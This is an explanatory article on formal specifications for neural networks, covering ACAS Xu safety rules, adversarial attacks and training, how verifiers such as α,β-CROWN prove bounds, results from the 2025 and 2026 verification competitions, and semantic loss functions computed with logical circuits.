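# Enforcing formal specifications on neural networks: semantic loss functions, certified robustness and their limits

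## What does it mean for a neural network to satisfy a formal specification?

A formal specification of a neural network states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For example, it might forbid an aircraft's collision-avoidance network from reporting "clear of conflict" when another plane is close ahead, or require an image classifier to give the same label to two pictures that differ imperceptibly. Specifications matter more as engineers build networks into controllers and other safety-critical software. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* that these networks are then subject to the same obligations as conventional code, so someone has to write down what they must do and check that they do it.

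A network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers z from the layer before by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and applies a nonlinear function σ to each result, giving σ(Wz + b). A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A neural network learns its weights from examples x with known answers y, starting from arbitrary values. A loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for all the weights, measures how far the network's output on x is from y. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The aim is a low average loss on data that resemble the training data, and the procedure includes no rules unless someone adds them.

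### The form of a specification, with three examples

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a specification as a pair of sets. For every input in a set X, the output must lie in a set Y:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

A counterexample is an input x in X whose output falls outside Y. One counterexample refutes the claim that the network satisfies the specification, but when X is continuous, checking that finitely many inputs produce outputs in Y is not enough to prove it.

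The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware. Researchers built a prototype replacement from 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

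Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks. Their third covers an intruder that is directly ahead and closing. In feet, radians and feet per second, X is the set of inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960,

and Y is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this rule for all 42 networks to which they applied it. Another rule failed in an instructive way. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The team decided that the behaviour was acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample shows that network and rule disagree, and an engineer still has to decide which of them to change.

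The second example is local robustness: the predicted class stays the same for every input within a stated distance ε of a given input x₀. The usual distance is the l-infinity norm, written ‖x − x₀‖∞, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, then, every pixel may move by up to ε, all of them at once. If i is the class that the network predicts at x₀, the two sets are

X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε} and Y = {outputs in which class i scores above every other class}.

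A claim that a network is "robust" is incomplete unless it names the input x₀ and the perturbation size ε. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary input points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, they found an input within ε = 0.05 that changed the advisory, and proved that no such input exists within ε = 0.025. At three others, they proved robustness even for ε = 0.1. Local robustness requires the output to be stable, not correct, so a network that gives x₀ and all its neighbours the same wrong label is locally robust at x₀.

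A rule can also concern only how the outputs fit together. Suppose a network has n separate yes/no outputs and exactly one of them should be true. In logic, with A, B and C for three outputs, that reads

(A ∨ B ∨ C) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ C) ∧ ¬(B ∧ C),

or "at least one, and no two together". Here X is the whole input space and Y contains the output vectors with a single "true". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use this formula as their simplest case and go on to harder ones, such as "the chosen edges form a path from start to goal".

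### Why accuracy on data does not imply a rule

When people say that a network "satisfies" a rule, they may mean that no test input violated it, that an attack found no violation, or that somebody proved the rule holds either near one given input or over a whole region of inputs.

Test data give the weakest of these. Accuracy is an average over a finite sample, whereas a specification covers every member of X, including inputs that no one collected. Testers had run earlier versions of the collision-avoidance system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks. A grid with only 17 values for each of five inputs has about 1.4 million points, and a network can violate the specification between any two of them.

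A network that is accurate on test images can fail on altered copies of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then shifted each pixel of the same test images by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that raised the loss, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. The result is old, and the shift is large.

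Networks break rules about combinations of outputs for a different reason, and they do so without an attacker. Small error rates on individual outputs compound, and a loss that scores each output separately does not penalize invalid combinations. Xu and colleagues trained a network with such a loss to mark the shortest path through a four-by-four grid. It got 85.91% of the individual edges right, but only 6.99% of its outputs formed a valid path between the required points. The grid has 24 edges, so if errors were independent, about 2.6% of outputs would have every edge right (0.8591 to the 24th power). The measured figure was 5.62%. Adding a penalty for invalid paths raised the share of valid ones to 69.89% but lowered edge accuracy by almost three percentage points.

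### Attacks and adversarial training

An attack is a search for a counterexample. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which reverses the logic of training: it holds the weights fixed and changes the input so as to raise the loss. From a random starting point in the permitted set around x₀, it repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)) ).

For each input coordinate, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its value in x₀ back to a distance of ε.

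Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary gradient step then updates the weights using the perturbed input instead of the original. This training gives partial robustness. On MNIST, the retrained network kept 95.6% accuracy against a one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

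The MNIST figures fall as the attack gets stronger, although the network stays the same. Empirical robustness, the share of test inputs on which a given attack finds no violation, depends on the attack as well as the network and is an upper bound on the true figure. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated runs of PGD ended at very similar loss values, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

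Counterexamples that attacks miss do exist, at least in networks trained to contain them. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify certain preselected inputs by a narrow margin while resisting PGD everywhere else nearby. They discarded every case that a stronger attack could break, which left 206 planted counterexamples. In each of these cases the attack found nothing, even though the network is not locally robust there. The construction is artificial and gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such counterexamples, but it shows that a failed attack does not prove robustness.

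### What a proof covers

A proof of local robustness around an input covers all of the infinitely many points within ε of it, but no others. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have been proved locally robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. Part of the gap is undecided, because the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 658 of the 10,000 test images. The certified accuracy covers only the neighbourhoods of 6,604 test images, so a new photograph would need its own proof.

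The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder ahead covers a whole input region that isn't centred on a data point. Its proof applies to every encounter within the stated limits, whether or not anything similar appeared in training. One set of problems in the 2026 competition goes further, with safety certificates for control tasks where the property must hold at every point of a bounded state space. Proofs over regions are feasible for ACAS Xu partly because it has only five inputs and someone could say in physical terms what should happen in each part of the space. For images, nobody knows how to write down the set of all pictures of a cat, which is one reason so much of the literature works with small neighbourhoods of known examples.

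A verifier is the program that produces the proof. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they analyze a set somewhat larger than the set of the network's real outputs. If the larger set lies inside Y, the rule holds; otherwise, the question stays open. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so running times can grow very rapidly in the worst case. Their complete method ran out of time on one of the ten rules and on four networks for another.

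An implementation of a sound verification method can still be unsound. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou appeared to prove every instance in a set of image-recognition problems because of a fault in its use of an external solver, Zhou and colleagues report. Counterexamples they planted then exposed bugs in three leading verifiers. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT in 2026 that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. A few entrants do not attempt soundness. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and refines the extremes it finds, and can return "holds" as a high-confidence guess. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) label that verdict unsound in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

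Even a correct proof about a network covers only one component of a larger system. The ACAS Xu rule constrains the network's five scores, but the system also includes sensors that estimate distance and speed, logic that picks one of the 45 networks, an aircraft that takes time to turn, and an intruder that also moves. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the advisories prevents collisions, and left that to future work. Showing it requires different methods because it concerns a closed loop, in which the network and the physical system it controls affect each other.

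### Two ways to train for a rule

Since ordinary training does not deliver these properties, researchers change the training. One approach adds a logical loss, a penalty computed from the formula itself. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, minimise the average of

prediction loss + λ · (largest logical loss within ε of the data point),

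where λ sets the balance between fitting the data and obeying the rule. They use PGD to look for that largest value, so a violation that PGD misses goes unpunished. The penalty can express much more than robustness. In one of their tests a network reads the visible faces of a die from a photograph, and the rule excludes combinations that no real die can show. A low penalty is still not a proof. Capucci and colleagues note that for one well-known translation of logic into losses, a loss of exactly zero is equivalent to satisfying the formula, but that in practice the loss never reaches exactly zero.

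The other approach, certified training, replaces the attack's estimate of the worst case with a proved upper bound on the loss over the whole neighbourhood, and trains the weights to lower that bound. A verifier can usually establish the resulting network's robustness, but the network is often less accurate on ordinary inputs. Both approaches only choose the weights. A sound verifier still has to determine whether the finished network satisfies the rule at inputs it wasn't trained on.

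## How does a verifier prove a property of a trained network?

Most verifiers calculate bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a given set, then check whether those bounds satisfy the property. The bounds are usually wider than the true ones, and much of the research on verification is about tightening them without requiring too much computation.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the main methods. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and let

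z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The rules y ≤ 4.5, y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 are all true because the maximum of y is 2, reached at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The methods differ in how many of these rules they can prove.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps one interval for each neuron. A program can store the interval as a centre c and a radius r, meaning [c − r, c + r]. For a layer with weights W and added vector b, the update is

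new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A negative weight turns an interval around but does not make it narrower, so the radii always add up. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval.

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so z₁ and z₂ each have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which is the interval [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1. Adding the two intervals gives centre 2 and radius 2, so 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. This proves y ≤ 4.5 but leaves the other two rules undecided.

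The method is sound but incomplete, because the final interval contains every output the network can produce and also some that it cannot. For y to equal 4, both z₁ and z₂ would have to equal 2, which requires x₁ = 2. Each interval is correct, but the pair omits the fact that raising x₂ raises z₁ and lowers z₂ by the same amount. The pairs (z₁, z₂) that can occur form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The two intervals together allow the whole surrounding square, which has twice the area.

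### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation replaces the fixed limits with straight-line functions, so that the bounds keep track of which inputs they depend on. Weighted sums of such functions are exact. Only the ReLU has to be approximated, and only in some cases. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 then h = z, and if u ≤ 0 then h = 0. The neuron is "stable" in both cases and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, it is "unstable", and its output satisfies

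αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u). *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes it as the tightest linear upper bound. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 + (z₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

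The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This proves y ≤ 3 as well as y ≤ 4.5, but not y ≤ 2.5.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, apply the same substitution to deep networks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a recursion. To bound a weighted sum of a layer's outputs, the verifier first finds l and u for each neuron in that layer, using the bounds it has already built for earlier layers. It then replaces each unstable ReLU with a line, chosen according to the sign of the neuron's weight in the sum. Finally, it substitutes z = Wx + b, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It repeats these steps until only the inputs remain. The last step is simple arithmetic, because the smallest value of a sum a·x over a box with centre c and radius r is a·c −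 |a|·r.

The slope α matters when the rule requires a lower bound. If both neurons in the example use the same α, then y ≥ αz₁ + αz₂ = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α. Setting α = 1 gives y ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The method called α-CROWN searches for the best α by gradient ascent. Because every choice of α is sound, the search can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

No choice of α lowers the upper bound of 3. Any method that bounds each neuron separately, using only the fact that its input lies in [−2, 2], has to allow h = (z + 2)/2. Shmuel and Katz (2026) call this kind of limit the convex relaxation barrier in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*.

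### Branch and bound

Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases in which fewer neurons are unstable. To prove y ≤ 2.5, a verifier can start by splitting on the sign of z₁:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≤ 2, so this case needs no further work.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁, and y ≤ z₁ + (z₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3. The bound is still too high, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of z₂.
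- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ ≤ 2.

The maximum is 2, and all three rules hold. The verifier had to finish only three cases, not all four combinations of signs, because one bound was good enough before the second split. Such savings make the method practical, since an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs.

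| Method | Upper bound on y | y ≤ 4.5 | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 2.5 | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4 | proved | undecided | undecided | yes | no |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | proved | proved | undecided | yes | no |
| Branch and bound on signs | 2 | proved | proved | proved | yes | yes |

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the ReLU inputs have finitely many sign combinations and the network is linear within each one. A linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find the exact maximum for each combination. If the rule is false, at least one combination contains an input that breaks it, and the verifier can run the network on that input to confirm the violation.

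A fast verifier also has to use the sign conditions. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y = 2x₁. Over the whole input square, 2x₁ can be as low as −2, but no point near x₁ = −1 satisfies both conditions. The β-CROWN method subtracts a non-negative multiple of each quantity that the case makes positive. This can only lower the expression, so the bound stays valid. Here, subtracting z₁ and z₂ once each gives 2x₁ − z₁ − z₂ = 0, so y ≥ 0. As with α, every allowed value of the multiples gives a valid bound, and the program searches for good ones. The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two ideas with branch and bound, and it won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026.

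The order of the splits also matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a neuron's relaxation error as the area between its bounding lines and the exact ReLU. Fixing the neuron's sign removes that error, so a verifier tries to split the neuron that will improve the final bound most. A poor choice doubles the number of cases but barely improves the bound.

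A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of x₁ into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] and applying linear relaxation to each part gives upper bounds of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which prove y ≤ 2.5. Unlike splitting on signs, however, input splitting would never finish proving y ≤ 2, because some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where z₂ = 0 and the upper line lies above the true value.

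Results from the 2026 competition suggest when each kind of split is useful. The rule was true in 139 of its 186 ACAS Xu problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that applies linear relaxation without splitting, proved 54 of them. Agate, an early-stage tool that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85, and α,β-CROWN proved all 139. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input space finely. On malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 rules that α,β-CROWN proved, and Agate proved none.

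### Exact solvers and the NP-completeness result

Other complete verifiers pass the problem to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines reasoning about true/false cases with a procedure for a specific kind of mathematics, such as linear arithmetic. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017), the predecessor of Marabou, is built on the simplex method for linear constraints. It temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z), repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits on a neuron's sign only when repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses another technique from these solvers. When a combination of signs leads to a contradiction, it records the conflict and skips other cases that contain the same combination.

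Mixed-integer programming describes each unstable neuron with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the earlier linear relaxation, with the same upper line. The solver therefore also has to branch, and tighter bounds l and u make the problem easier to solve. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for some smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

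None of these methods is fast on every problem, and the NP-completeness result explains why. A ReLU network can represent a logical formula made of three-term clauses, where each clause needs at least one true term. Each input stands for a true/false variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 1 if all three are false. Replacing a with 1 − a gives "not a", so one such neuron can represent any three-term clause. For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only at the ends of the range, which rules out intermediate values. Some input makes all of these expressions zero exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such formula quickly, and no known algorithm does that.

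The result describes the worst case, and practical problems may be much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 such formulas, each with up to 100 variables and encoded as a network. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools decided all 100 correctly.

### Tighter relaxations in 2026

A better relaxation can avoid some splits altogether. In the example, every possible pair (z₁, z₂) lies in the diamond, and over the diamond

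h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

The two sides are equal at all four corners, and since the left side is convex, it cannot exceed the right side anywhere between them. The right side equals x₁ + 1, so y ≤ 2 follows without any splitting. This is a multi-neuron relaxation, in which one inequality covers both neurons and uses the relation between their inputs.

Finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small subset, chosen with the kind of heuristic a verifier uses to decide where to split. They reason that a neuron worth splitting is one whose individual bounds are too loose. They added the method to Marabou and tested it on local robustness for fully connected MNIST networks. It solved 49% more queries than the basic version and cut running time by 17%. They compared it with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so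 the test does not show how it compares with α,β-CROWN.

Chiu and colleagues work on perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The allowed perturbations form a ball, and replacing it with an interval for each coordinate gives a box that includes many perturbations outside the ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, added ellipsoids whose axes line up with the coordinates, but these fit well only on networks trained to limit how sharply the output can change.

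The new method keeps the image of the previous layer's set under the weight matrix, much as the diamond above is the image of the input square, and adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to suit that shape. An exact treatment would need semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 neurons. The method instead uses a simpler sufficient condition that runs on graphics processors. It was tested on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without that special restriction, a setting where the standard tools had been weak. It raised verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound.

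### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs tools on the same problems, on cloud machines of equal cost. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks and the extended track had six. A benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants to be in the regular track.

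A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. A tool that guesses therefore loses points on average unless it is right more than 15 times in 16. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that its best tool receives 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total in the regular track. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, which came ninth:

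| Tool | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Rules proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation once. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate tools are better mainly at proving properties. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the problems that simple relaxation could already prove.

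Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques described above and finished less than 3% behind the winner, with no answers marked wrong. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, a family of shapes that also records how neurons depend on shared inputs.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the regular problems. Almost a third of those problems came from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It solved 91% of the rest.

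The 2025 competition was smaller. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered and one withdrew, and that the competition used 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks under the same points system. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It solved 2,575 of 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. Several difficult benchmarks moved up from the extended track in 2026, so the slightly lower share solved that year does not mean that the tools got worse. On networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the winner solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 of 200 in 2026.

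### Which networks are still out of reach

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for this network, which ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. The tool also solved every problem in a benchmark of specially structured networks with only two inputs and up to 67 million parameters.

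The number of unstable neurons helps predict how hard a property will be to prove. A larger perturbation radius widens every interval, which makes more neurons unstable and each relaxation looser, so Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound usually becomes less effective as the radius grows. A benchmark called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, and the same property becomes harder to prove. A network with simple behaviour can therefore still be hard to verify because of how it is written.

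Networks with strong certified robustness are also hard to verify. The designers of a 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on six networks, including the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier, which had 658 timeouts. About 5% of the 60,000 problems timed out, but the rate reached 14% for one of the wider networks. The designers then chose 60 problems, deliberately including many slow ones. The winner solved 38 of them, and SuperSimple proved none.

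Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are hard to verify even when they are very small. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its range. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies curved functions, so each step needs its own relaxation. After the designers removed the easy problems, the winner proved 123 of 200, while a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200. The designers had also removed problems on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its verdicts on the 77 problems that the winner left open need confirmation.

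In 2025 and 2026, no tool proved the property in any of the 45 problems on traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all +1 or −1. This is mostly because the properties were false. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the problems in 2025 and 36 in 2026.

The competition included no large language model. The closest was its text benchmark, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons labels the list. The proof covers only the classifier, and only for inputs inside boxes drawn around the numbers for reworded sentences. If the language model turns a new rewording into numbers outside these boxes, the guarantee does not apply.

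## What does a semantic loss measure, and what does minimising it achieve?

A semantic loss is small when a network's outputs are likely to satisfy a logical rule and large when they are unlikely to. It treats each output as the probability that a statement is true, and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the rule is to hold if the statements are independent. The rule relates the outputs for a single input, as in "exactly one class is true". Rules about all inputs in a region also require a search over inputs.

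Let the network's outputs be the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Xu and colleagues define the semantic loss of a rule α, up to a constant factor, as

L(α, p) = −ln Σ [ ∏ pᵢ over the true outputs × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over the false ones ],

where the sum runs over every true/false assignment that satisfies α. The sum is the weighted model count, and each term in it is the probability of drawing one permitted assignment.

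Take the rule "exactly one of A, B and C" and the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

- Only A is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- Only B is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- Only C is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The weighted model count is 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.541. The remaining probability, 0.418, belongs to assignments with no true output or more than one.

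The effect of training depends on how the count changes with each probability. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) uses the fact that the derivative of the count with respect to one output is the count with that output fixed to true, minus the count with it fixed to false. For A this is 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46. For B and C it is −0.39 and −0.38. A step of gradient descent therefore raises A and lowers the other two. If the correct answer is B, the step goes the wrong way, because the rule contains no information about which class is right. Xu and colleagues therefore add the semantic loss, multiplied by a small weight, to an ordinary loss on labelled data.

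### Why this formula?

Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of axioms. A stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one. An assignment that is certain and satisfies the rule must have zero loss. The rule "A is true" must have loss −ln p, the usual loss for a label, where p is the predicted probability of A. When two rules concern separate sets of outputs, the loss for requiring both must be the sum of their losses. Finally, for two rules that can't both hold, there must be a constant K such that K to the power −L, where L is the loss, adds up: its value for the rule "either one holds" is the sum of its values for the two rules. They prove that the negative logarithm of the weighted model count is the only function that satisfies all the axioms, apart from a constant factor.

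The theorem's last two axioms already require the exponential of −L to behave like a probability over independent outputs, so anyone who rejects independence can reject the derivation too. More usefully, the axiom about stricter rules implies that equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Differentiable logics, which translate "and" and "or" into arithmetic one symbol at a time, often lack this property. If "and" means multiplication and A has probability 0.6, then "A" scores 0.6 but "A and A" scores 0.36. Xu and colleagues also tried a fuzzy-logic penalty on two encodings of the exactly-one rule. One gave a constant value and the other stayed within 0.01 of a constant, so neither provided a usable training signal.

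### Computing the count with a circuit

A network with n outputs has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which is almost 17 million for the 24 edges of a four-by-four grid. Xu and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates once, before training. They then replace each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition.

This gives the right answer only if the circuit is decomposable and deterministic. In a decomposable circuit, the inputs to each AND gate share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. In a deterministic circuit, the inputs to each OR gate are never true together, so no assignment counts twice. With probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B, a plain OR gate for "A or B" would wrongly give 0.9. Rewriting the formula as "A, or else B without A" gives the correct 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. One pass up the circuit computes the count and one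 pass down computes every derivative, each in time proportional to the circuit's size.

Circuits save time by reusing partial results. For the exactly-one rule, the calculation goes through the outputs in order and keeps only two numbers: the probability that none has been true so far, and the probability that exactly one has. In the example, these are 0.3 and 0.7 after A, then 0.24 and 0.62 after B. Adding C gives 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 again. The number of steps grows in proportion to n, while the direct formula needs about n² steps.

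Some rules have no known small circuit. If every probability is 1/2, the weighted model count is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so a fast method for computing it would also count the solutions of any formula. That problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) gives ordinary Sudoku as an example. Its rules consist of 810 statements that two cells differ, but no existing compiler can turn them into a circuit of manageable size.

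### Approximating the count

Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Maene and colleagues prove that estimating a derivative of the count to within a given relative error, with high probability, is NP-hard. Drawing random assignments and seeing how many satisfy the rule takes about 2ⁿ draws to find a satisfying assignment when only one of the 2ⁿ exists and all probabilities are 1/2. Sampling gets easier as the network becomes more confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to read digits from the sums of four-digit numbers, the sampled gradient was useless at first and became accurate after about 700 steps.

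Another method is to stop the compiler early and use the part of the circuit it has finished. That part omits some satisfying assignments, so it gives a lower bound on the count. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025), in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, show that a good lower bound can still have a bad gradient. Their example is the formula (¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) with probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65:

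| Circuit | Count | Derivative for x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.6485 | +0.15 |
| Exact | 0.65175 | −0.175 |
| Upper bound | 0.6535 | −0.35 |

The lower bound is within 0.5% of the exact count, but training on it would move x₁ in the wrong direction. Dierckx and colleagues build the upper bound from the violating assignments that the compiler has already found, which takes almost no extra computation, and average the two gradients. In this example the average is −0.1, which has the right sign. They also prove a limit on the error, which depends on how far apart the two counts and the two gradients are. They tested the method on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, without a neural network attached. Their AIhub article *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) reports steadier results with both bounds than with either alone,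 although a single bound sometimes generalised better.

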